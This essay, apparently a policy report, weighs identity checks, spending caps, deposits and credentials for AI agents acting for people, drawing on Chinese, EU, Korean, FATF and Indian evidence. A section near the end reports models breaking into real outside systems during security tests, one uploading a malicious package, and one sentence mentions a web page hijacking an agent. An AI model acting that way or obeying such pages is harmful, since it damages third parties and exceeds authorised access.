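In China the obstacle is the police ministry's check. 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), which has governed the ministry's service since July 2025, bases the check on statutory identity documents, and a person who has the document may still fail the face scan. He and colleagues accept that people who cannot pass the check cannot bind an agent, and they cite research showing that face recognition works less well for some groups than for others. They offer no remedy, because the ministry's service is responsible for appeals. Their main answer is that binding is voluntary, since no Chinese law requires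 it and a service may accept agents without it. They also concede that the pressure to enrol will grow as more services ask for the credential.

Someone who has enrolled can lose access later. When an authorised agency asks, the Center can block one person's agents by disabling the reference number behind them. He and colleagues list unsettled questions, including which agencies may ask and how the person could appeal. If an official wrongly blocked a shopkeeper, all her agents might stop working at once.

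The EU wallet requires a high standard of identity proofing, which many undocumented migrants will be unable to meet. People without a suitable phone will also be unable to use it. The regulation therefore requires that use be voluntary, that people without a wallet not be put at a disadvantage, and that other existing ways of identifying oneself stay available. These protections are stronger than China's because they bind services as well as the state. However, they were designed for people and do not specify what a website should accept from an agent whose principal has no wallet.

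Adler and colleagues give the fullest reply. They recognise that credentials based on government ID would miss hundreds of millions of people, and that refugees may struggle to get or keep one. They propose that different issuers accept different evidence, so that someone without documents could enrol with a biometric or through people who vouch for her. They also suggest that services use the credentials for extra features and leave basic access open. In one of their examples, a government gives a credential to everyone with a taxpayer number. Josefina has one, so she could enrol, and her agent could use the credential on a marketplace or a job site. The credential would not get her the bank account, because the bank has to know who she is, and Adler and colleagues recommend the credentials only where a legal identity is not strictly necessary.

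Alternative evidence such as vouching can show that a person exists, but Adler and colleagues note that it is poor at showing that she has not already enrolled through a different circle of friends. Websites want the credential largely because it is limited to one per person, and each website chooses which issuers to trust. Many would have good reason to reject an issuer that relied on vouching alone, which could exclude the people vouching is meant to help. Adding a biometric check would help catch duplicates, but it would put off some of the people who chose vouching to avoid one.

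Even a voluntary credential can make matters worse for people who can't get it. Adler and colleagues expect honest principals to verify their agents to show that they are trustworthy, so failing to verify becomes a warning sign. That inference is sound only if nearly all honest people can enrol. Suppose a hypothetical marketplace has 1,000 honest users and 20 fraudsters, and that 50 of the honest users can't get a credential and the fraudsters don't try. Before credentials, about 2 percent of users are fraudsters, and the marketplace may serve everyone. Afterwards, fraudsters make up 20 of the 70 unverified users, or 29 percent. The marketplace might well block the whole group, even though most of its members have done nothing wrong.

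Adler and colleagues would reply that doing nothing also harms people. As AI becomes harder to tell from people, websites may come to distrust every stranger, which would hurt some groups more than others. If so, the 50 would eventually lose their access either way. How soon depends on whether marketplaces can contain the 20 fraudsters without a credential, for example through small spending limits or deposits.

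## The case for admitting unidentified agents under limits

The hypothetical marketplace had 70 users without a credential, 50 of them honest and 20 of them fraudsters. It could restrict their trades so that it can lose at most $25 on each user, instead of blocking them all or serving them on ordinary terms. The 20 fraudsters could then cost it at most $500. If it earns $12 from each of the 50 honest users, it takes in $600 and comes out at least $100 ahead without identifying anyone.

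People who would admit unidentified agents think most tasks can do little harm at worst, and that a gatekeeper can keep it that way by limiting what the agent may do. They argue that the gatekeeper needs the principal's name only when the possible loss is large or irreversible. Shops already work this way. A newsagent sells a stranger a paper for cash because it has the money before she leaves, while a car-hire firm checks a licence before handing over the keys.

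A name helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone pursues it, whereas a limit also caps the damage in advance, whether the principal is a thief, the agent has misread its instructions or an attacker has hijacked it. The $150 limit in Josefina's mandate would still hold if a malicious web page tricked her agent into paying a stranger.

### A slower lane for agents without IDs

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this idea in *IDs for AI Systems*. Each running instance of an AI system would carry an ID, a unique string with information attached. The basic version would include documentation of the system, a record of its past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. They would add the user's identity only when the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure, and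 they suggest it might be visible only to government authorities.

An ID of this kind is useful even without a name. Suppose someone's agent malfunctions and floods several discussion forums with posts. The forums can report its ID to the company that runs it, which can shut down that one instance. Or suppose a scammer tells one agent to create a dozen others that make phone calls. Investigators can follow the links between their IDs back to the first agent, then use a warrant to get the user's details from the operator. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so in this case the IDs mainly save time.

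Services could admit agents without an ID at a reduced rate. A limit of one request every ten seconds would hardly bother someone whose agent is filling in a form, but a thief trying 100,000 stolen passwords at that rate would need more than 11 days. Chan and colleagues think it might be reasonable to require IDs for large financial transactions, and for phone lines, messaging and other services that let an agent contact people, since an agent that can persuade people to act can do much more damage.

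They recommended only "limited experimentation". They worried that people who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an ID, so a strict service would lock them out or push them towards a commercial operator. As a remedy, they suggested a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that supplies websites with security certificates. They also feared that if most agents carried IDs, the rest would be at such a disadvantage that users would have no real choice. Slower access for unidentified agents is useful only while services continue to offer it.

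### Signature, permission and limits

Loosemore's (2026) Public Digital briefing *Know Your Agent* has the same title as Birch and Hoffart's work but relies much more on limits. It advises public services and established businesses to run three checks on every request that matters.

1. **The operator.** The service checks the digital signature of whoever runs the agent. The rule is "No signature, no entry."
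2. **The permission.** It checks that what the person allowed covers this exact action, and that the permission has not expired or been cancelled.
3. **The service's own limits.** It applies spending caps and a list of allowed actions, and asks the person afresh before doing anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so she can see what happened and challenge or undo it. If not, the service refuses and gives a reason, which Josefina's bank did not do. If a tenant's agent reported a broken boiler and also tried to end her tenancy, the council would accept the report and refuse the second request, because she never allowed it. Only the first check identifies anyone, and it identifies the operator.

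Many agents will not present a signature. Some work inside the user's own browser or phone, so they look to the service like an ordinary logged-in customer. Loosemore therefore treats a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person pressed the button, and relies on caps, confirmations and receipts to protect everyone when there is no other evidence.

An agent that admits to being software but has no signature is turned away, while the same agent posing as a person gets in, subject to the same limits, so honest hobbyists would learn to hide what they are running. Chan and colleagues' slower lane avoids this problem by serving unsigned agents that declare themselves.

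Spending caps suit payments better than public services, and Loosemore does not know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing. A shop can refund a mistaken purchase, but a receipt does little for someone whose agent missed the deadline for a benefits appeal. Volume is also a problem. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400 percent after a commercial AI platform began filing them. The platform's users were people rather than autonomous agents, but a spending cap would not have helped because each objection cost little and was presumably lawful. The British government has given its own services little direction. In November, Loosemore wrote in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) that, as far as he knew, nobody senior had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens.

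### Proving permission without naming the person

For the second of those checks, Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can often confirm an agent's permission without learning who gave it.

A service can admit an agent without knowing who owns it, much as a cloakroom attendant returns a coat to whoever holds the ticket. For example, someone could pay for a parcel locker and receive a digital token that opens it once before Friday. Her agent presents the token, and the locker company verifies its own signature on it. Anyone who steals the token could also open the locker. Designers can reduce that risk by making the token work only with one agent's cryptographic key, which still doesn't reveal the agent's owner.

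Flanagan worries about what services could piece together if they could link one person's agents. Someone might ask an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Browsing records would show that she had looked at airlines, but the agent's instructions would also reveal her condition, her budget and the interview. Flanagan does not oppose identification in general, and thinks settling liability is perhaps the most compelling reason for it. But she argues that services want to identify agents for several reasons, including commercial ones, and that each reason calls for different information.

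Legislators have also begun to define agents by the limits on their authority. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, covers agents that act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and generally requires them to keep real-time records of their actions (Fortune, 2026). The Mills Review, carried out for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), called for consumers to be able to grant limited and revocable authority too. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it also called for a digital identity for the person an agent acts for, so that firms can verify who is granting the authority.

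In finance there is a good reason for that addition. A token proves permission only if the person who issued it had the right to grant that permission. A locker company knows the issuer had that right because it sold the locker. A bank can know it for an existing customer, who logs in to her account, but Josefina has no account yet for a token to refer to, so the bank must identify her before it opens one. Flanagan's argument helps her with nearly everything except opening the account, which is what she set out to do.

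### Making someone else pay

Operators could answer to victims in place of unnamed users, and British regulators have been moving in that direction. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). At a DRCF event recounted in its *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the competition regulator said that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do. That principle clearly covers a shop's own chatbot, but it is less clear how much it covers when a customer sends a general-purpose agent to cheat somebody.

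The FCA could go further, because it can require a licence. It has warned that a firm cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Its main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, borrow or invest, according to Albu (2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). It also wants agents to have clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

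An operator that had to compensate victims could treat the losses as a business cost and insure against them. Suppose it has 100,000 users, and each month one in 1,000 of them cheats somebody out of $200. The losses come to $20,000, or 20 cents a user, and an insurer might cover them for a little more. That could easily be cheaper than checking 100,000 passports. But a service without identity checks attracts people who want to avoid them, including cheats. If the share of cheats rose to one in 20, the cost would be $10 per user a month, honest customers would leave, and the insurer would probably insist on identity checks. Operator liability therefore lets each company decide whether to ask for names, and some will choose to ask.

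*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a stricter system. Agents taking economically significant actions would have to be registered under a legal entity called an A-corp, and businesses would have to check their credentials. Businesses that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. This would leave little room for agents without an A-corp. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and to a few others where strangers must deal with each other or one side knows far more than the other. Under this version, Josefina's agent could look for work or compare rents without registration.

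### Why caps fail when accounts are cheap

All these limits apply to each agent or account, so they fail if a fraudster can cheaply get more of them. The marketplace made $100 because its 20 fraudsters had one account each. Each bad account can cost it $25, so it can cover the losses from at most 24. If the 20 fraudsters opened 200 accounts between them, they could cost it $5,000, and it would do better to block everyone.

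Whether the fraudsters will bother depends on two numbers. Let *k* be the cost of each new account and *g* the amount that someone can gain by abusing it within the cap. Running *n* accounts then earns

*n* × (*g* − *k*).

Suppose a fraudster can use each account to take goods that cost the marketplace $25 and resell them for $20. If an account costs $1 to set up, 200 accounts earn the fraudster 200 × ($20 − $1) = $3,800. If an account costs $21, the fraudster loses $200. The number of accounts affects only the size of the profit or loss, so a cap deters a profit-seeking attacker only if *k*, the cost of an account, exceeds *g*, the fraudster's gain from it. The marketplace could instead lower the cap until *g* falls below $1, but honest users could then buy almost nothing.

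The gain has to include everything an account can take before the marketplace closes it. A limit of $5 a day still allows $150 over 30 days. Catching half the accounts before they take anything cuts the average gain from $20 to $10, which is still ten times the cost. Rate limits are also weak, because a thief can use more agents. The thief with 100,000 stolen passwords needed 11 days with one agent, and would need about 17 minutes with 1,000.

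Some attackers do not want money, so the comparison between *k* and *g* does not apply to them. Someone with a grudge against a council and $500 to spend can buy 500 accounts at $1 each. If each account files a complaint that takes a clerk ten minutes to read, the clerk has about 83 hours of extra work. A higher *k* reduces the damage proportionally but does not remove the motive.

### How cheap fake agents are today

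The best measurements come from ERC-8004, an open system for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. It is designed to require stronger checks as the stakes rise. Customer ratings are supposed to suffice for small jobs, while larger ones call for collateral or cryptographic proof that the work was done properly. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the system's launch in January to mid-May, and found no live deployment of the part meant to handle larger jobs.

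The part for small jobs was easy to manipulate. The median cost of faking a reputation was between 0.27 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. Even at 5.5 cents, a $20 gain would repay the cost more than 360 times. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as part of coordinated Sybil activity. Removing those reviewers' ratings left more than three-quarters of the rated agents on two of the three blockchains with no valid reviews. The researchers looked for reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. A shared source is strong grounds for suspicion but does not prove that one person controlled the accounts.

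This market is young and rather artificial. Only 3 to 15 percent of registered agents had a valid file listing a working service. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 550,000 registrations by October and over 160 million payments in the year to June on x402, a related payment system. But Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that x402 volumes had fallen materially and that incentives may have produced the early numbers. An ordinary website that asks for a phone number has a higher *k* than this market, though probably not as high as $20.

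*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) offers a proof that nobody can impersonate a registered agent without breaking its digital signature. But signatures do not stop someone from registering thousands of new agents, each with a valid signature. The defence against that is the cost of registration.

### Replies that raise the cost, and the people they exclude

One reply is to limit each person instead of each account. If the marketplace accepts only one-per-person proofs, such as the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues proposed, a fraudster who can't use anyone else's identity can take $20 only once. The proof has to belong to the principal because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, an agent has no body to scan and anyone can copy it at almost no cost. But requiring this proof brings back the enrolment problem, because the people who can't get the credential are the ones the marketplace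 was trying to serve by admitting unidentified agents.

A deposit excludes different people. Suppose the marketplace holds $25 from each unverified user and returns it after 60 days without trouble. A fraudster's cost per account rises to $26, which is more than the $20 gain, while an honest user loses only the use of her money for two months. Josefina could pay this without showing a document. Someone with no money to spare could not, and neither could someone who has only cash if the marketplace takes deposits by card. Selling deposit vouchers for cash in shops would help people who have only cash, but not those with no money to spare. The marketplace also needs a fair way to decide who forfeits a deposit, or it will have an incentive to find violations so that it can keep the money.

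Deposits become expensive as the limits rise. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models someone who runs an agent with a good reputation and can either keep earning honestly or cheat once and start again under a new identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money a month for a 2 percent fee. If its owner values a dollar next month at 95 cents today, the fees are worth $400 in total, which is $600 less than he could steal. (This ignores what he could earn later under a new identity.) Letting the agent handle $10,000 a month because it has good reviews widens the gap that a deposit would have to cover from $600 to $6,000. Raising an agent's cap as it builds up a record can therefore make cheating more tempting.

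In this example, a deposit of $750 would make honesty and theft equally attractive if tying up the money cost 1 percent a month. If it cost 6 percent because the owner had to borrow at a high rate, a deposit would encourage theft, since each $100 would reduce the proceeds of theft by $100 and the value of staying honest by $120. Gatta and colleagues find that, in general, deposits discourage cheating in this way only when the monthly cost of holding them is below the rate at which the owner discounts the future. A large company can meet that condition more easily than a sole trader on expensive credit.

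Zhang and colleagues avoid the comparison between *k* and *g* by capping the total that a group of strangers can take. Each participant sets how much it will risk on others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the payer to the payee. Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest seller up to $10. The seller can invent 10,000 more sellers that vouch for one another for millions, but he can still take at most $20 because all money from honest agents has to pass through those two links. The limit held in their tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. An honest newcomer also starts with no links. To get one, she has to either pay a fee for a link from a set of founding members, whom somebody has to choose, or persuade a member to do business with her first. This is much easier than getting a passport for someone with good connections, but it is hard for someone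 who has just arrived.

A gatekeeper can also limit the losses it accepts from each operator. A marketplace might admit any number of agents from one company until the unpaid losses they cause reach $5,000. A fraudster could not get around that limit by inventing more users, and inventing a licensed company is much harder. But honest users share the limit with fraudsters, so a few fraudsters could get all of the company's agents blocked. The operator will want to prevent that, and the simplest way is to ask its customers for identification. People who run their own agents have no operator to vouch for them and would get only the access the marketplace gives to unsigned agents.

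A marketplace could let users choose between a credential, a deposit and a reference from a charity that knows them. Few honest people would be unable to provide any of these, but fraudsters would pick whichever cost them least. If borrowing a credential costs $50, a deposit $26 and a false reference $5, a fraudster can get in for $5, and a cap that lets someone gain $20 by cheating would not deter them. The marketplace could still accept references if it set a separate cap for each route, so that a user with only a reference could start with small purchases on which a cheat would gain less than $5.

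## Whether identification catches or deters wrongdoing

A cap limits what a cheat can take, whoever the cheat is. People who want every agent tied to a verified person expect identification to also catch some wrongdoers and deter others. People who would admit unidentified agents under limits doubt that it does much of either, and this is a good part of why the two groups disagree.

A name leads to a penalty only if the gatekeeper asks for it, it belongs to the person responsible, and somebody pursues the case and wins it. With invented chances of 50, 70, 10 and 50 percent for these four steps, the overall chance of a penalty is 1.75 percent, well short of the 4 percent needed for a $5,000 fine to deter a $200 fraud. If every gatekeeper always got the right name, the chance would rise to 5 percent. No identity rule could raise it further, because the remaining steps depend on victims, police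 and courts.

Nobody has yet measured what a general duty to identify agents would achieve. The closest evidence comes from banks, firms that sell companies, and a South Korean law on online comments.

### What money-laundering reviews changed

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets the international standards against money laundering. Its 40 recommendations to countries include making banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The FATF cannot force a country to follow them, but it publishes lists of countries with serious failings, and a listed country can lose foreign investment and banking relationships.

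Comparing strict countries with lax ones reveals little about whether the rules work, because strict countries also tend to be rich. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) avoids this problem by using the timing of FATF reviews. The FATF reviews each country about once every ten years, in an order that it fixes in advance and that mostly follows the previous round. Countries do most of their tightening under review. On a four-point scale, their average score rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after a review, and by only 0.07 in the seven or so years before the next one. The timing therefore works somewhat like an experiment. The paper matches each reviewed country with five others that were not under review and had similar income, population and earlier compliance, and follows them all from two years before the review to four years after.

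Recorded money-laundering cases rose by 31 percent in the reviewed countries relative to the others, though the true figure could be under 10 percent or over 50. Fracassi and colleagues also looked for changes in the crimes that produce the dirty money, using measures of corruption, bribery, drug prices, overdoses and human trafficking, and found none they could distinguish from chance. Recorded fraud rose by about 11 percent, but the evidence for that rise is weak, and it could reflect either more fraud or better detection.

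They warn against concluding that the rules fail. Better detection raises recorded crime while deterrence lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out. The crime data are noisy, and the drug price data cover only Western Europe. Four years may be too short for criminals to change their habits. A drug dealer may also launder money through a country with weaker rules and keep dealing at home. These are good reasons to withhold judgment, but the results would look much the same if the rules had no effect on crime.

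The study also cannot show how much of the 31 percent came from knowing customers' names, because a review changes many things at once. Fracassi and colleagues acknowledge that governments may simply enforce existing laws more strictly during an FATF review.

Estimates of the share of illicit funds that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate range from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. At the top of that range, a criminal moving $100,000 would lose $1,100 on average, which many shops would pay in card fees on the same sum. One estimate puts illicit funds at $3.1 trillion in 2023, and 1.1 percent of that is about $34 billion. Complying with the rules directly costs $200 billion to $400 billion a year. This comparison understates the rules' effect because it leaves out prison sentences, the expense of laundering money in more complicated ways, and the people they deterred from trying.

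Some evidence supports the argument that people do business more readily when they know whom they are dealing with. Foreign direct investment rose by about 8 percent after a review, but cross-border trade fell by about 4 percent, a drop that Fracassi and colleagues attribute to the cost of checking large numbers of ordinary transactions. An investor can absorb the cost of one thorough check on a factory purchase. Most of what people want agents to do is more like cross-border trade, with many small transactions and a check on each.

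### Asking firms for an anonymous company

A rule may also fail because the people who should ask for identification don't. Criminals hide behind shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and own property. FATF standards require that authorities be able to find the person who controls such a company. In practice, that depends on the firms that set up companies for customers.

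For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed firms that set up companies. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need. Some consultants came from low-risk countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Others worked in government procurement in countries known for corruption, or advised Muslim charities from Saudi Arabia, a profile that international guidance treats as a warning sign for terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so any consistent difference in the replies came from the customer's profile.

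Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for the certified photo identification that the standard calls for, and 22 percent asked for no identification at all. Counting the many firms that never replied, a customer had to approach about 12 firms to get one offer of an untraceable company. If each firm had the same independent chance of making such an offer, someone who emailed 30 firms would have about a 93 percent chance of receiving at least one. Sending those emails would have taken a person an afternoon in 2011, and an AI agent could do it in a few minutes.

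Firms paid little attention to risk. In the international sample, 8.9 percent of emails from the corruption-prone consultants drew an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.7 percent of those from the low-risk ones. The share for the terrorism profile was 5.4 percent, and fewer firms answered those emails. Telling firms about the rules made them no more likely to comply. When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of emails that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, but the share that drew an offer without identification did not rise.

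Firms in tax havens followed the rules better than firms in rich countries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), a later account, reports that a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres to get an untraceable company, but only about 10 in the OECD group of mostly rich countries. In the separate American sample, 10 of 1,722 firms asked for notarised documents. The most encouraging result for supporters of identification is that firms almost always asked for documents in several countries that regulate them and check whether they comply.

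Writing stricter rules seems to achieve less. The 2022 paper also reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of reform, when getting an untraceable company took about 10 approaches instead of 11. Findley, Gullo and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, because the list of firms had changed and the second search may have found more firms that never answer foreign customers. They speculate that one cause of the lack of improvement is the popularity of public registers of company owners that don't check entries, such as the British register, which included a Mr Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven".

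A law requiring verified agents would also depend on the firms that issue credentials. If hundreds of companies could issue them, a fraudster would need to find only one careless issuer. To prevent this, gatekeepers would have to accept credentials only from issuers that a regulator audits. An audit is a modest expense for a bank but might be too expensive for a small charity that vouches for refugees, and without the charity some honest people would have no way to get a credential.

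### Straw principals

Even a careful issuer records whoever shows up to be identified. Suppose a fraudster pays a student $50 to pass a face scan and hand over the account, then uses an agent to collect deposits on flats that don't exist. The police correctly trace the agent to the student, who never spoke to a victim and can't repay anybody. The fraudster's risk hardly changes unless the student knows who he is and is willing to say so.

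He and colleagues, who helped build China's system for binding agents to people, expect a market in verified accounts to develop around it, as they think has happened under every real-name scheme. They write that tracing will reach a definite legal person, but that person may not be responsible, and finding the one who is can take ordinary detective work that no identity system provides.

Their design also makes a straw principal cheap to use. Because the police ministry checks each person only once, a $50 identity spread over 1,000 agents costs 5 cents per agent. A marketplace that bans one agent cannot recognise the next one the same person links. Only a government agency can ask the State Information Center to block all of that person's agents. A cap tied to a personhood credential would handle this case better because it would apply to all 1,000 agents.

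He and his colleagues still think attribution is indispensable, because a victim who can monitor everything an anonymous agent does, or ruin its reputation, may still have nobody to sue. That is true, but a victim who sues a student with $50 would recover little.

A straw principal, someone paid to lend their identity, is still more useful to the police than no name at all. That person has a phone and a bank account and remembers who paid them, and having to recruit them makes the fraud more expensive. But the people most willing to rent out their identity for $50 are presumably those who need the money, and they are the first to be questioned. A rule that makes verified identities valuable therefore moves some of the legal risk from organisers to poor people with valid identity documents.

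### South Korea's real-name rule

Identification could also work without catching anybody, if people behave better when they know they can be traced. South Korea tried this nationally. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors had to verify the identity of anyone who posted, using the national resident registration number. Two years later the threshold fell to 100,000, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Users could still post under a nickname, but investigators could get their names from the website, so the rule resembled identity escrow.

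The best evidence in its favour comes from *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012), which compared two political discussion forums over the 60 days before and after the law took effect. On the forum where people used nicknames, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16 to 3.71 percent, whereas it had risen over the same weeks a year earlier. The share barely changed on the other forum, which already displayed real names.

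A fall of more than a quarter is substantial, but its cause is unclear. Most large Korean sites were already verifying users at sign-up, so the law gave the forum little new information about its users. The publicity may have reminded people that they were traceable. Among users who had sworn before the law, those who posted only once a month became less likely to swear again, while the heaviest posters became more likely to.

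Later evidence gives the rule less support. Poynter (2012) reported that a study by the Korean communications regulator found malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent under the rule. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the 2012 election campaign, when many sites had already dropped the identity checks. On sites that still verified users, 18.1 percent of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5 percent on the others.

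That gap does not show that verification makes people ruder, because only five of the sites still verified users, and a small group of prolific commenters wrote nearly half the comments there, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. The gap remained after Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much people wrote, but they could not adjust for every difference between the newspapers' readers. They also found less abuse from people who logged in through a social media account, which let other readers visit their profile (10.7 percent of comments, against 17.0 percent). Those people chose to be visible and may already have been politer, but the result fits the idea that commenters care more about what other readers think of them than about a record that an investigator might request.

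The rule also required websites to collect information valuable to thieves. Poynter's report describes Korean sites as inundated by hackers, presumably looking for identities. In July 2011 hackers took the personal details of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. Large sites had been collecting registration numbers before 2007, so the law was not the only reason those companies held the data. A thief could use a stolen number to pass a check as its owner, so a breach on this scale weakens the checks that depend on the number.

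People who disliked South Korea's real-name rule could use sites it didn't cover. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). YouTube avoided the rule by disabling uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). The Constitutional Court annulled the rule in August 2012. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) reports that the judges found it violated privacy and had done little to reduce the libel it was meant to stop. In 2022, however, the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on public institutions' own message boards, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

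Swearing at politicians is very different from stealing, and people often do it on impulse. Someone planning to use an agent for fraud has time to weigh the risk. That could make fraudsters easier to deter than commenters, but it also gives them time to find a straw principal.

### When the operator's name is enough

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their own models entered real companies' systems during tests.

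In these incidents, the company that ran the agent had also set the task, so it was both operator and principal, and there was no customer to find. Its name led the victims to the party that could stop the agent, correct the mistake and pay for the damage. The verified name of the engineer who started the test would have added very little.

Agent identity would not have prevented the break-ins, because a website can refuse an agent's unsigned booking request, but an intruder doesn't use the booking page. The instance IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed might have shortened the clean-up if the operators had attached them to everything leaving their networks.

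If a customer of a commercial agent service orders a break-in, prosecuting that customer requires their name. The operator can close the account, preserve the records and perhaps compensate the victim if its safeguards were poor, but it did not choose the crime. It can often supply a lead without having checked a passport, because it holds payment details, a phone number and a history of use. Those records identify the user less reliably than a face scan would, though both methods fail if the user has someone else open the account.

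People with bad intentions can also run a downloaded model at home, with no company behind it, and they will not register the agent or sign its requests. A rule requiring operators to identify themselves therefore works on firms with a reputation and assets to lose, but victims of these attackers must still rely on ordinary security and police work.

### Which harms a user's name helps with

| Harm | What a verified user's name adds | What may do more |
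|---|---|---|
| Someone commits a large fraud under their own identity | A defendant who may be able to repay | Little else, unless the operator pays |
| A customer disowns an order that she did place | Useful evidence, if the record also covers that order | A signed mandate for the purchase |
| An organised group commits fraud through straw principals | Somebody to question | Audited issuers and caps on each person |
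| Many people each steal $60 | Almost nothing, because nobody pursues the cases | Caps, refunds and operator liability |
| One person poses as a thousand | Nothing beyond proof that the accounts belong to different people | A credential limited to one per person |
| An agent makes a mistake, or an attacker hijacks it | The name of someone who meant no harm | Limits on what the agent may do |
| An operator runs a careless test | Nothing | The operator's name |

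Names are most useful against people who act deliberately, use their own identity and have something to lose, such as an ordinary customer tempted to deny making a $900 purchase. Professional criminals can get around identity checks, and when an agent goes wrong by itself, there is no decision that a penalty could have changed. There is little evidence that names deter wrongdoing in the cases between these. A gatekeeper that demands a name for every small task would certainly turn away some customers, for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

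Josefina's bank still has a legal duty to know who she is. But her name is useful because it can be traced to her, and a genuine consular card with her photograph links the two about as well as a driver's licence does. The bank would lose very little accountability by accepting the card.

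## Who loses access when identity checks are tightened

If Josefina's bank agreed to take her consular card, it would still have to check that the card was hers, and some honest people fail that check whatever document they hold. Gatekeepers seldom find out who these people are. The best evidence comes from two Indian states that introduced fingerprint checks in welfare programmes and worked with the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar to choose by lottery which areas got them first. In Andhra Pradesh, the poor received more money and nobody seems to have lost their benefits. In Jharkhand, more than a million entitled people lost their food rations for a time.

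### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

India guarantees rural households 100 days of paid manual work a year, and Andhra Pradesh also paid small pensions to people who were old, widowed or disabled. Wages came through post offices, and a good deal of the money was stolen. A village official might report that a labourer had earned 150 rupees when she had earned 100, hand her 90 and keep 60. Some officials claimed wages for real people who had received neither work nor pay, or for people who did not exist.

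Under the new system, contractors recorded people's fingerprints and issued smartcards that stored them. To collect her wages, a worker put her card into a machine in the village, usually run by a local woman. The worker then scanned a finger that the machine chose at random, and if the print matched the card, she got her cash and a receipt. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) compared 112 subdistricts that got the cards first with 45 that got them more than two years later, in districts with about 19 million rural people.

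Workers in the card areas waited 6 to 10 days less for their wages, compared with the usual 34 days, and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Their earnings from the scheme rose by 24 percent although the government spent no more, so the extra money came out of what officials had been taking. The economists estimate that the share of wages that didn't reach workers fell from 31 to 18 percent. That estimate is less certain than the rise in earnings, because many households had several job cards and the economists had to work out how many.

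Access did not fall either. The share of households that did some work for the scheme was 42 percent in the areas without cards and 7 percentage points higher in the areas with them. Officials who could no longer claim wages in a villager's name without her knowledge seem to have given her real work instead. Pension enrolment did not change. The worst-paid households in the card areas did at least as well as those elsewhere, though comparing groups can't rule out that some individuals lost.

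The check was much looser than it sounds. Once 40 percent of a village's recipients had enrolled, everyone there collected from the new payment agent, including people with no card, whom she paid in cash and recorded on paper. After two years only about half of all payments went to cardholders. People without cards gained as much as cardholders from faster payment, while theft fell only among cardholders. (The lottery did not decide who within a village got a card, so this comparison is weaker than the others.)

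Paying people without cards also left room for fraud. About 11 percent of households on the work rolls did not exist or had moved away for good, and the cards made no clear difference to that share. Muralidharan and colleagues at first regarded the manual payments as a loophole, but came to suspect that these payments had protected honest people who could not get a card or whose fingerprints could not be verified. They also suspected that tolerating some payments to ineligible recipients may have been prudent.

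### Aadhaar and food rations in Jharkhand

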